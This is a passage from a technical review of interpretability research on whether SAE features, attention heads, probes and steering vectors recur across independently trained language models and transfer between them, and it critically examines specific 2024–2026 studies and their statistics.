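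Random networks have explainable features because they still preserve some structure in the text. The same token always enters the network as the same vector, and random layers don't erase the differences between tokens, so an SAE can find features such as "the word 'bank'". Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each feature. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but remained tied to one or a few tokens throughout random models. They therefore conclude only that a good average explanation score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned, and not that SAEs fail on trained models.

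Stability across seeds distinguishes trained models from models with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, they found few stable features, although many features still had high explanation scores. Stability and a plausible explanation are therefore different kinds of evidence, and a feature with both is more credible than one with only a plausible explanation.

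### Real units or a useful decomposition

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would find the units in which a model actually represents information. The stable features support a modest version of this hope. They recur over dozens of seeds, carry most of the signal, and largely disappear when the model has random weights. They also tend to be the features that occur most often. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average cosine similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. Song and colleagues conclude that consistency is achievable and that researchers should report it routinely.

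Paulo and Belrose draw the opposite lesson and regard SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. On this view, an SAE can be accurate and helpful without being the only correct decomposition. Their strongest evidence is that even features with clear meanings can appear under one seed but not another. In their tests, features also became less consistent across seeds as the dictionary grew, whereas larger SAEs would ideally converge on the model's true features.

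As with the networks trained on permutations, agreement between seeds can't settle which interpretation is right. All the SAEs in a comparison share a training objective, and if it favours the wrong directions, SAEs trained from different seeds can all learn the same wrong ones. Principal component analysis returns the same axes every time it is run on the same data, but this is no reason to think that the model computes with those axes. The set of stable features also depends on the analyst's choices, as the differences between ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK show. Instability is therefore stronger evidence against a feature than stability is for one, though even an unstable feature may belong to a subspace that the model uses.

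The available evidence favours the more cautious reading for whole dictionaries. Barez and colleagues likewise advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition and to report how stable they are. For a single feature, they recommend interventions that test whether it is necessary and sufficient for the concept to appear in the model's responses. A feature that passes can support a claim about the model even if other SAEs divide the same information differently.

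Claims that a model lacks a feature are hard to support with a single SAE. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35 per cent of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A researcher who finds no deception-related feature in one SAE has therefore learned little about whether the model represents deception, since another seed might have produced one.

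## Attention heads in independently trained language models

Retraining a language model with a different seed produces new attention heads, and whether a finding about an old head holds in the new model may depend on how the head is described. There is no reason to expect the head's index to carry over, because heads within a layer have no fixed order. Its depth, its function and when it appears during training might all carry over, and researchers have measured each of these in retrained models.

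### Matching heads by their attention patterns

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 1,210 language models to find out how closely attention heads recur. The models cover 26 combinations of architecture and optimiser. Of these, 24 are small, with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, and half of the small ones have no feed-forward blocks. The team trained 50 copies of each small model on 2 billion tokens. The other two combinations use the 12-layer design of GPT-2 Small, one with each of the study's two optimisers, and have five copies each, trained on 9 billion tokens.

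To compare two heads, they use attention matrices. Row $i$ of a head's matrix shows how the head divides its attention at token $i$ between that token and the earlier ones. Since the rows and columns stand for tokens, matrices from two copies are directly comparable, even if the copies' residual streams use different coordinates. On a three-token prompt, a head that always attends to the previous token has the matrix $A$, and a head that divides its attention equally between the current and the previous token has the matrix $B$:

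$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Written out as vectors of nine numbers, the two have a cosine similarity of $2/(\sqrt3\sqrt2)$, or 0.82. The stability of head $h$ in copy $m$ is then

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\cos\!\big(A_h^{(m)}(p),\,A_j^{(n)}(p)\big)$$

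where $N$ is the number of copies, $\mathcal P$ is a set of 100 prompts, and $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of copy $n$. The formula averages the similarity over prompts, picks the best match in each other copy, and averages over the copies.

The table uses invented numbers to compare one head from a four-head layer with candidate heads in three other copies of the model. Each number is the head's similarity to one candidate, averaged over the prompts.

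| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy B | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Copy C | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Copy D | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The head's stability is (0.92 + 0.88 + 0.60)/3, or 0.80. The best match has a different index in each copy, which doesn't affect the score. The average doesn't show that copy D, unlike copies B and C, lacks a close counterpart. Two heads can also have the same best match, so high scores don't guarantee a one-to-one correspondence.

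### A dip in the middle layers

In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and feed-forward blocks, average stability was close to 1.0 in layer 1 (counting from 1), fell to about 0.70 in layer 5 and then rose again. In the 8- and 12-layer architectures, the least stable layer was always near the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers widened as models got deeper. When Bali and colleagues allowed a head to match heads in any layer, the scores rose slightly but the dip remained. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, although middle-layer heads often matched best with heads in neighbouring layers.

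The dip may partly reflect how similar the heads within a layer are. In a single model, heads in the early and late layers had similar attention patterns, while those in the middle layers were more distinct. If eight heads in a layer all do nearly the same thing, any of them will be a good match for any head in another copy. A score near 1.0 in layer 1 is therefore weaker evidence that a particular head has recurred than the same score in layer 5.

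Stability also fell sharply when the prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but some of the fall may come from the way similarity is calculated. The first token can only attend to itself, so the first row of the attention matrix is the same for every head. If two heads each attend to one token at a time, and never to the same one after the first row, their similarity on a prompt of $n$ tokens is $1/n$, which is 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50.

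The most worrying claim in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* is that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers. Bali and colleagues zero-ablated each head, measured how much worse the model predicted text, and correlated this damage with the head's stability, separately for each layer. The correlations tended to become more negative with depth, but Bali and colleagues describe them as small and somewhat noisy. Each correlation uses only 8 to 16 heads, and with 8 heads it has to exceed about 0.7 in size to be statistically significant. The paper's plain-language summary limits the claim to "some deeper layers".

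Heads can also be unstable because the model hardly uses them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes two such heads in a two-layer transformer, where removing either one changes the loss by less than 0.0001. Their weights are about as large as those of useful heads but differ from seed to seed, because training does not push them toward the same values. Without an ablation test, a low stability score is therefore weak evidence about a head's importance.

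### Weight decay and the residual stream

Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 architectures with more than two layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Bali and colleagues therefore tried weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. They compared their baseline optimiser, Adam without weight decay, with AdamW, which included it.

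With AdamW, heads became more stable in all the models without feed-forward blocks and in the 8- and 12-layer models with them. Shallower models with feed-forward blocks gained little. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, stayed almost the same, so models that predict text about equally well can differ in how stable their heads are. The evidence is clearest for the small models, because the published settings for the GPT-2 design double the learning rate as well as changing the optimiser. Developers of large language models usually apply weight decay, so the AdamW results are the better guide to models in use.

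Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured this with centred kernel alignment, which computes how similar the activations are for every pair of prompts in each copy, then measures how well the two copies' patterns of similarity agree. Rotating one copy's residual stream doesn't change the result.

The heads' score is a cosine between attention matrices, which is on a different scale from CKA, so a cosine of 0.7 is not directly comparable to a CKA of 0.9. Applying CKA to the heads' outputs would be a fairer test. CKA also does not change under rotation, so a high score does not show that a particular direction has the same meaning in two copies.

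*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that copies represent similar information. It builds on Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI released with 154 checkpoints (saved snapshots) from each training run. The researchers trained nine more copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A new seed changed both the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read seven kinds of linguistic information from the activations, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic. The probes' accuracy followed a similar course during training in every copy.

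The copies also had similar accuracy on benchmarks, except for two of the 410M runs, whose loss spiked during training. But they often gave different answers to individual questions. Agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, which means that two copies agree on about 62 per cent of questions if they choose each of four options equally often. Because the copies behave differently, some of the differences between their heads probably reflect differences in what the models compute, and not just in how they compute it.

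Larger models may agree more as training continues. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity* (Smith, Reddy and Schwab) reports that the output distributions of 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed in seed, data order or choice of data became more similar during training. In PolyPythias, however, agreement peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps and then fell. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the early peak arose because all the models first settled on the same wrong default answers.

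### When heads appear, and where

Trott used the new Pythia seeds to study heads that attend to the previous token. He took nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14M to 410M, and ran them on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, a head's score is the average attention from each token to the one before it:

$$R_h=\frac{A_h(2,1)+A_h(3,2)+\cdots+A_h(n,n-1)}{n-1}$$

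In all four model sizes, the score of the best head rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier and the score peaked higher. The timing is less exact than the fit suggests. Trott's checkpoints double in spacing up to step 512 and then jump to step 1,000, so two copies whose heads appeared 100 steps apart could look the same.

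The location of these heads was much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. Across model sizes, they tended only weakly towards the middle layers. This is compatible with the finding by Bali and colleagues that most heads have their best match at the same depth, because Trott looked for one specialised kind of head. Bali and colleagues averaged over every head in a layer, including many that resemble each other.

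One explanation for the two locations in Pythia-14M is that training can settle on any of several solutions. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in transformers without feed-forward blocks, trained on artificial tasks such as recalling which token followed another earlier in the text. When several circuits could solve the task, the starting weights determined which one the model learned. The boundaries between starting weights that led to different circuits were sharp, so a small difference in those weights could change the result. This explanation has not been tested on the Pythia models.

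The shared onset may depend on Pythia's training settings, since every Pythia model has the same batch size. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of sequences per batch, $B$, and the number of tokens per sequence, $C$. They found that induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads, begin to form after about

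$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. With Pythia's 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, this gives about 390 updates for the start of the rise. Halving the batch would delay it to about 500. Model size was not a significant predictor, and repeating six of the configurations with two more seeds each gave closely similar onsets. The time of appearance is therefore a good description for copies that share a training recipe. Under another recipe, the number of steps changes, but the formula still predicts it.

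### The same job in different heads

Even within one training run, a function can move from head to head. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. They used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that reached at least 80 per cent of the model's performance on each of four tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI). In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Late in training, head 9 in layer 5 stopped being the main successor head, while head 0 in layer 11 took on more of this behaviour.

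Task performance held steady during these changes, so Tigges and colleagues asked whether the algorithm had also stayed the same. They first worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160M solves IOI. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", induction heads detect that "John" is repeated. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name mover heads towards "Mary", which the name movers then copy. Copy suppression heads lower the score of "John".

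Tigges and colleagues then checked each link in this chain at many checkpoints. They measured the effect of disabling the relevant type of head as a share of the effect of disabling every component that could feed the same link. The share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the name movers and copy suppression heads together. It stayed stable as individual heads joined and left the circuit. The larger models showed broadly the same pattern, although they also used duplicate-token heads, which the 160M circuit lacked.

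The researchers selected the heads again at every checkpoint by testing how they behaved, so the result shows that heads of the same types kept performing the task, as one would want from a functional description. It does not show that retraining leads to the same algorithm, because checkpoints from a single run share their starting weights and much of their training, and the larger models were trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues also caution that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

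*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares ten copies of Pythia-160M, trained from different seeds, that all solve indirect object identification (IOI) with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy. It searches for the smallest set of attention heads sufficient to produce the answer, at a threshold of 0.9.

| Smallest sufficient set found | Copies |
|---|---|
| One head | 2 |
| Two heads | 4 |
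| Three heads | 3 |
| Five heads | 1 |

As in the search for edges, the cut-off can exaggerate small differences. Between neighbouring checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy, the size of the smallest set changed in 106 of 161 cases. But the copies also differ a lot without the cut-off: the best single head carried the answer on 99.4 per cent of prompts in one copy and on 23.6 per cent in another. Finding that one head carries the answer in one copy of Pythia-160M therefore doesn't show that one head does so in another. These counts also don't show whether all ten copies follow the chain that Tigges and colleagues described, and van der Wal and colleagues left the study of circuit formation in each seed to future work.

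There is some evidence that the overall division of labour among heads recurs in a much smaller model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied four copies of a two-layer model, each trained from a different seed, and estimated how changes to each head's weights affect the prediction of individual tokens. It mapped the tokens, placing them close together if the 16 heads affect them similarly. Tokens that start a word, end a word or repeat an earlier sequence tended to occupy the same regions of the map in all four copies, with some differences.

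### Other model families

Models from different developers differ in their data, tokeniser and architecture as well as their seed. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. He removed attention heads one by one, most important first, until a model had lost 80 per cent of its performance on a task. For indirect object identification (IOI), this took two to five removals in the Pythia models and one in the Qwen models. For induction, it took 22 in Pythia-1.4B and 6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

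Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share keys and values. He concedes that the two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and recipe, so isolating its effect would require matched models trained with and without it. The sharing also makes the counts harder to compare. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, so disabling one set affects six query heads.

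The critical Qwen heads may not be specific to the tasks. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall was in the first layer. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found "universal heads" in all the Llama models and two of the Qwen models it examined, typically in the first or second layer, and removing them damaged performance on many unrelated tasks. If Venkatesh's critical heads are universal heads, removing one shows that the model needs it, but not that it carries out IOI. Universal heads are also a partial exception to the finding that position varies, because they were in similar positions across models.

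Model families differ in a similar way on numerical comparison. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* covers models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and reports that Qwen models consistently use localised heads that write the relevant signal, while in other families the information emerges much earlier and is spread over more components. The position of important heads can still vary within a family. In Venkatesh's results for IOI, the most important head was in layer 23 of the smallest Qwen model and in layer 0 of the other two (counting from 0).

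*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) separates the content of a model's circuits from their location. Wilam compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs. For each construct, such as a "for" loop, he recorded which entries in the output of the feed-forward blocks were active on every prompt that contained it. He calculated the share of these entries that were inactive when the same keyword appeared only in a comment, a string or a name. The two models ranked the constructs similarly on this share, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek.

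The measurement may explain part of the gap in depth, because Wilam counted an entry as active if it exceeded 0.5 in either model, and activations can grow with depth at different rates in different models. The study covers only two models and no attention heads, but its practical advice fits the evidence on heads. A list of functions found in one model is a reasonable guide to what to look for in another, but a researcher who probes, patches or edits a particular layer should find the corresponding layer in each new model.

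## Directions, probes and steering vectors moved between models

Many proposed safety tools consist of a direction in a model's activation space. For example, a probe for false statements scores activations along one direction, while a steering vector might shift them along another to make the model refuse harmful requests. A developer who builds such a tool for one model would like to keep using it after retraining, or apply it to a different model.

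A claim that a direction is "universal" could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence. The same vector might work in two models unchanged. The same method might find a working vector in each model, but this takes labelled examples and a new fit every time. Or a map between the two models, fitted on ordinary text, might carry a vector from one to the other without labelled examples for the second model.

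### Fitting a rotation between two models

The simplest useful map is a rotation. Since a model's residual stream can be rotated without changing its output, two copies could hold the same information along different directions. If this is the main difference, a single rotation should align them.

The standard way to find it is the orthogonal Procrustes fit. A researcher runs both models on the same tokens and puts the activations into the columns of two matrices, $H_A$ and $H_B$. The fit returns the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings A's activations as close as possible to B's:

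$$R=\underset{Q^\top Q=I}{\arg\min}\;\|QH_A-H_B\|_F^2=UV^\top,\qquad\text{where}\quad U\Sigma V^\top=H_BH_A^\top$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The singular value decomposition on the right splits $H_BH_A^\top$ into a rotation, a stretch $\Sigma$ and another rotation, and $R$ is the product of the two rotations.

Suppose that model A represents two tokens as (2, 0) and (0, 1), and model B represents them as (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Then

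$$H_BH_A^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\4&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which is a quarter turn anticlockwise. The stretch factors were 4 and 1, and the fit has replaced both with 1. It now predicts that a third token, at (3, 1) in A, will be at (−1, 3) in B. Checking such predictions on tokens that played no part in the fit is the real test of the map. The fit also turns a steering vector (1, 1) from A into (−1, 1). Without the rotation, the vector would push B at a right angle to the intended direction.

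A rotation can't change a vector's length, so if the first token had been at (0, 3) in B, the fit would have returned the same $R$ and left an error of 1. An affine map, which multiplies by any matrix and adds a constant vector, could remove that error.

### One SAE applied to nine copies of Pythia-70M

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (May 2026), independent researcher Jordan McCann applied this method to nine copies of Pythia-70M. McCann trained SAEs at seven points in one copy's residual stream and applied them to the other eight copies. McCann scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is negative when a reconstruction is worse than always guessing the mean activation. The average over copies ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across the seven points, and was negative after layer 2 and at every later point. When McCann first rotated the other copies' activations with a Procrustes fit,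 the same SAEs scored 0.85 to 0.99.

A tiny two-layer transformer trained on bracket sequences showed the same pattern. Rotation also helped within a single training run. An SAE moved between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia copy scored −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one, but this was tested on only one layer.

These results are good evidence against using an SAE unchanged in another copy. McCann goes further and argues that trained copies compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a uniformly random rotation, but that claim has several problems.

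### Testing the rotation account

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each copy and compared the decoder directions. The closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, which a random rotation would be unlikely to produce. The cosine of two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also uses for calibration. For Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.044, so even the closest of 4,096 random directions (the size of McCann's smaller dictionaries) would typically reach only about 0.16.

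McCann explains the mismatch by saying that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But the encoder and decoder work in the same space. If $h_B=Rh_A$, an equally good SAE for model B has the weights

$$W_{\text{enc}}'=W_{\text{enc}}R^\top,\qquad W_{\text{dec}}'=RW_{\text{dec}}$$

so the rotation moves the decoder as much as the encoder.

A shared starting point would explain the high similarity. If all the SAEs began with the same random decoder directions and moved little during training, their decoders would still be similar at the end, whatever the models had learned. The paper does not state how the SAEs were initialised. They were trained and evaluated on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 65,536 tokens in total, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues varied their training data from 10 million tokens upwards.

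The figure also looks odd beside results from a single model. EleutherAI trained two SAEs from different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-160M, and they shared only 53 per cent of their features. That test was stricter than McCann's, but one would still not expect SAEs on different models to agree more than SAEs on the same model. McCann published the code, so others can check whether the SAEs had the same starting weights. Feature numbers are arbitrary when the starting weights differ, so if features with the same number usually match across the two SAEs, shared starting weights are responsible. In that case, McCann's warning that decoder similarity is a misleading measure would not apply to studies that used different starting weights.

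The recovery after rotation doesn't depend on the decoder comparison, but explained variance is a lenient measure. In the bracket model, it was 0.94 to 0.98 even for random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation can therefore score well by lining up the directions of greatest variance, without matching individual features. A stricter measure is how well a feature's activity on the same tokens correlates between the two copies. On Pythia, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it, and between 15 and 51 per cent of features exceeded 0.5, depending on the place. The rotation recovers some shared structure, but much less than you would infer from explained variance.

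McCann fitted each rotation on a single batch and reports no test on held-out tokens. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters. If the batch contained all 65,536 tokens, each with 512 activation values, overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole recovery, but the paper gives no separate batch size for the rotation. A test on new tokens would be needed to measure how much of the recovery holds beyond the fitted batch.

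The evidence that the rotation is uniformly random comes mainly from two measurements. The average distance $\|R-I\|_F$ between the rotation and the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with $\sqrt{2\cdot512}=32$ expected for a random rotation. The eigenvalues of $R$, which lie on a circle, were also spread as evenly as those of random rotations. But a highly regular matrix can pass both tests. The matrix that moves every coordinate down one place, and the last one to the top, is exactly 32 from the identity and has evenly spaced eigenvalues. McCann separately ruled out matrices that only reorder coordinates, but expressing this matrix in rotated coordinates gives many others that do not simply reorder coordinates and have the same distance and eigenvalues.

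The p-values of about 1.000 in all 56 comparisons add little evidence that the rotations are random. If the test's assumptions held, p-values would vary between 0 and 1 even for random rotations. But the test assumes independent data, and the eigenvalues of a random rotation are more evenly spaced than independent draws, which pushes the p-values toward 1. The fit can also make $R$ look random. Before the first block, Pythia's activations vary along very few directions, so the data hardly constrain the rest of $R$. The tests are compatible with a random rotation, but they mainly show that the two copies' coordinates are unrelated on average, as expected from separate random starts.

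McCann says in the abstract that the Procrustes fit transfers steering vectors, but reports steering results only without the rotation. McCann built three vectors on one Pythia copy, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them unchanged to other copies. They changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original copy's, which McCann calls "inverted" transfer. McCann measured the change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so it can't show whether a vector pushed the model in the opposite direction. The vectors may simply have disrupted the other copies. In the summary *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann still only predicts that rotation will improve steering.

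In the bracket model, one vector that altered the count of open brackets transferred to other copies unchanged. At one strength, its effect in those copies was 1.02 times its effect in the original. The copies had identical, frozen output weights, which kept the vector's direction the same in all of them. Separately trained language models have no shared frozen weights to keep their directions the same.

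McCann invites scrutiny of the random-rotation claim and says the account would be refuted if rotation failed to improve SAE transfer between a pair of models with over 10 billion parameters. So far, the evidence comes from one author and models with at most 71 million parameters.

### Rotations that work on new sentences and new tasks

Models that share neither language nor training text provide better evidence that a rotation can align separately trained models. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used the Goldfish models, which have the same architecture but were each trained on a single language. They took about 5,000 pairs of translated sentences per language pair, fitted a Procrustes rotation on 80 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. For each test sentence, the nearest activation in the other model belonged to the correct translation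 88.7 per cent of the time with the rotation and 0.2 per cent without it.

An affine map had a smaller squared error than a rotation but found the right sentence less often (81.4 per cent of the time). Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because an affine map can distort angles to reduce the error, while a rotation preserves them.

They then used the same rotations to transfer facts between models. They took the English model's activation for one country, rotated it, and inserted it into another model processing a prompt about a different country's capital. This raised the probability of the first country's capital for 66 to 85 per cent of 870 country pairs, depending on the language. Activations from the receiving model itself, which set a ceiling for the method, worked for 76 to 98 per cent. Random activations worked about half the time, and unrotated English ones less than half the time.

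Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the fit used whole sentences and the test used single words in a different task. The percentages are somewhat optimistic, though, because Zhou and colleagues started the patch at whichever layer gave the best results for each language. They also counted any rise in the correct capital's probability as a success, even if the model's answer stayed the same.

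*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies a similar safeguard to steering. It fits a Procrustes map on the vectors for one set of concepts, uses the map to transfer vectors for other concepts, and compares the results with those from random directions and from a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs. Running this kind of test on McCann's vectors would show whether rotation improves them.

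### Maps between models of different sizes

Researchers usually fit affine maps between models whose residual streams have different widths, because a rotation of the full space isn't possible. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map exists between any two models that share a tokeniser and training data. They argue that each model's activations are a projection of one larger set of shared features. In their experiments, steering vectors from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model kept their effect in the 9-billion-parameter version, including one that made the larger model write about dogs.

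Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of tool in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, using affine maps fitted in both directions between two sizes each of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. In one check, they passed GPT-2 Small's layer 6 activations through the map and ran GPT-2 Medium from layer 10 on the result. The combination had a loss of 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 Small alone (3.07) and worse than GPT-2 Medium alone (2.77). For Gemma, the combination was worse than either model alone.

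To carry an SAE from the small model to the large one, Chen and colleagues map the large model's activations down, apply the SAE, and map the result back up. The whole procedure is equivalent to a new SAE with the weights

$$W_{\text{enc}}'=W_{\text{enc}}P_\downarrow,\qquad W_{\text{dec}}'=P_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}}$$

plus adjusted constants, where $P_\downarrow$ and $P_\uparrow$ are the matrices of the two maps. It beat a random SAE but was clearly worse than one trained on the large model. One reason is that it can only read and write as many dimensions as the small model has. It was more useful as a starting point for training, where it reduced the computation needed by 30 to 50 per cent at high levels of explained variance.

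Probes transferred better than steering vectors. On eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on mapped activations from Pythia-160M as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language worked well after transfer for some languages and hardly at all for others, and they tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following format instructions transferred less well.

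*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map between Llama 3 models on the vectors they use to score each output token, instead of on activations. Steering vectors moved from the 1B and 3B models to the 8B model had effects similar to the originals in most cases.

The models in each of these pairs belong to the same family, so they usually share a tokeniser and much of their training data. Success between them is therefore weak evidence that a map will work between models from different developers.

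### Truthfulness probes across three model families

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested transfer between model families, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted maps between the models on 12,800 neutral texts, without labelled examples of truthfulness or sentiment, and then used the maps to transfer directions for both concepts.

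They found that a probe and a steering vector need different maps. A steering vector $\delta_A$ is a movement in activation space, so the forward map carries it. A probe $w_A$ reads a score from A's activations. To use it on B, one first has to translate B's activations back to A, which amounts to applying the transpose of the reverse map:

$$\delta_B=M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A,\qquad w_B=M_{B\to A}^{\top}\,w_A$$

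The two formulas give the same result for an exact rotation but differ when the models use different scales. Suppose that B represents A's point $(x, y)$ as $(x, 10y)$. A steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), but a probe that computes $x+y$, whose weights are also (1, 1), becomes (1, 0.1), about 79 degrees away. In the experiments, probes moved into Gemma with the steering formula kept at most 17 per cent of their above-chance performance.

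Sadeghi and Becker measured probes by the chance that a random true answer scores higher than a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The models' own best probes scored 0.96 to 0.98. The researchers compared steering vectors at strengths that disturbed neutral text equally. The table gives the performance of transferred directions as a share of the performance of the receiving model's own direction, across the six ordered pairs of models. "Unknown" is a direction for questions that the model can't answer correctly.

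| Concept | Carried probe (above chance) | Carried steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| Unknown | 89–96% | 30–79% |

A probe with an original score of 0.97 that keeps 85 per cent of its margin above chance (0.5) scores 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.47, or about 0.90. That is a substantial result for a map fitted without any answers labelled true or false.

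Probes' lead over steering vectors is less certain than the table suggests, because scores close to 1 hide losses. Measured by how far apart the true and false answers are, probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept only 65 to 79 per cent of their performance when moved between models. They still beat the steering vectors in all six truthfulness pairs, but in only three of the six sentiment pairs. The maps also fit the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so some of the steering loss may come from the maps and not from differences between the models. Nine of the twelve pairs for these two concepts were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance.

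For probes, a Procrustes map, which is limited to rotation, did about as well as the more flexible map in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, sentiment probes carried into Gemma, the Procrustes map kept 57 and 76 per cent, while the more flexible map kept 86 and 91 per cent. The researchers did not test steering with the Procrustes map.

The truthfulness results are relevant to deception probes but don't show how well those probes would transfer. A truthfulness probe detects whether an answer is true, but a deception probe should detect an attempt to mislead, and a model can be wrong without trying to mislead anyone. The truthfulness directions and the test questions also both came from TruthfulQA, so the scores don't show how well the probes would work on other kinds of statements.

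### The same recipe in each model

Fitting a new direction in each model avoids the errors that come from mapping a direction from one model to another, and some findings about how to fit directions hold widely. A steering vector is usually the mean difference, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. The best probe also corrects for how much activations vary within each group. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes at ten depths in each model. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, depth and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe was.

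A developer who has an accurate probe for a concept can't assume that steering with the probe's direction will control that concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction changed the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering with the mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference steered the model even though it was a poor probe, with a score of 0.60.

Steering settings carry over between models less well than the method does. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), which studies how models respond to questions about made-up entities, found that Gemma needed a steering strength of 15, Qwen 5 and Llama 1. Some of this difference may be due to scale, because activations differ greatly in size between models. In the models that Sadeghi and Becker used, the average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama and several thousand in Gemma. But scale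 doesn't explain everything, because the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had a similar geometry to the smaller model and was still hard to steer with the same intervention.

Judging transfer by whether two vectors point the same way is also risky, because only an intervention in the receiving model can show whether a vector works there. When Sadeghi and Becker moved sentiment vectors into Gemma, the transferred vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector but steered about 70 per cent as strongly. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports the opposite case within one model, Qwen3.5 9B, where vectors from different question sets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, far above chance, but had no effect on behaviour.

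### Directions shared by fine-tuned models

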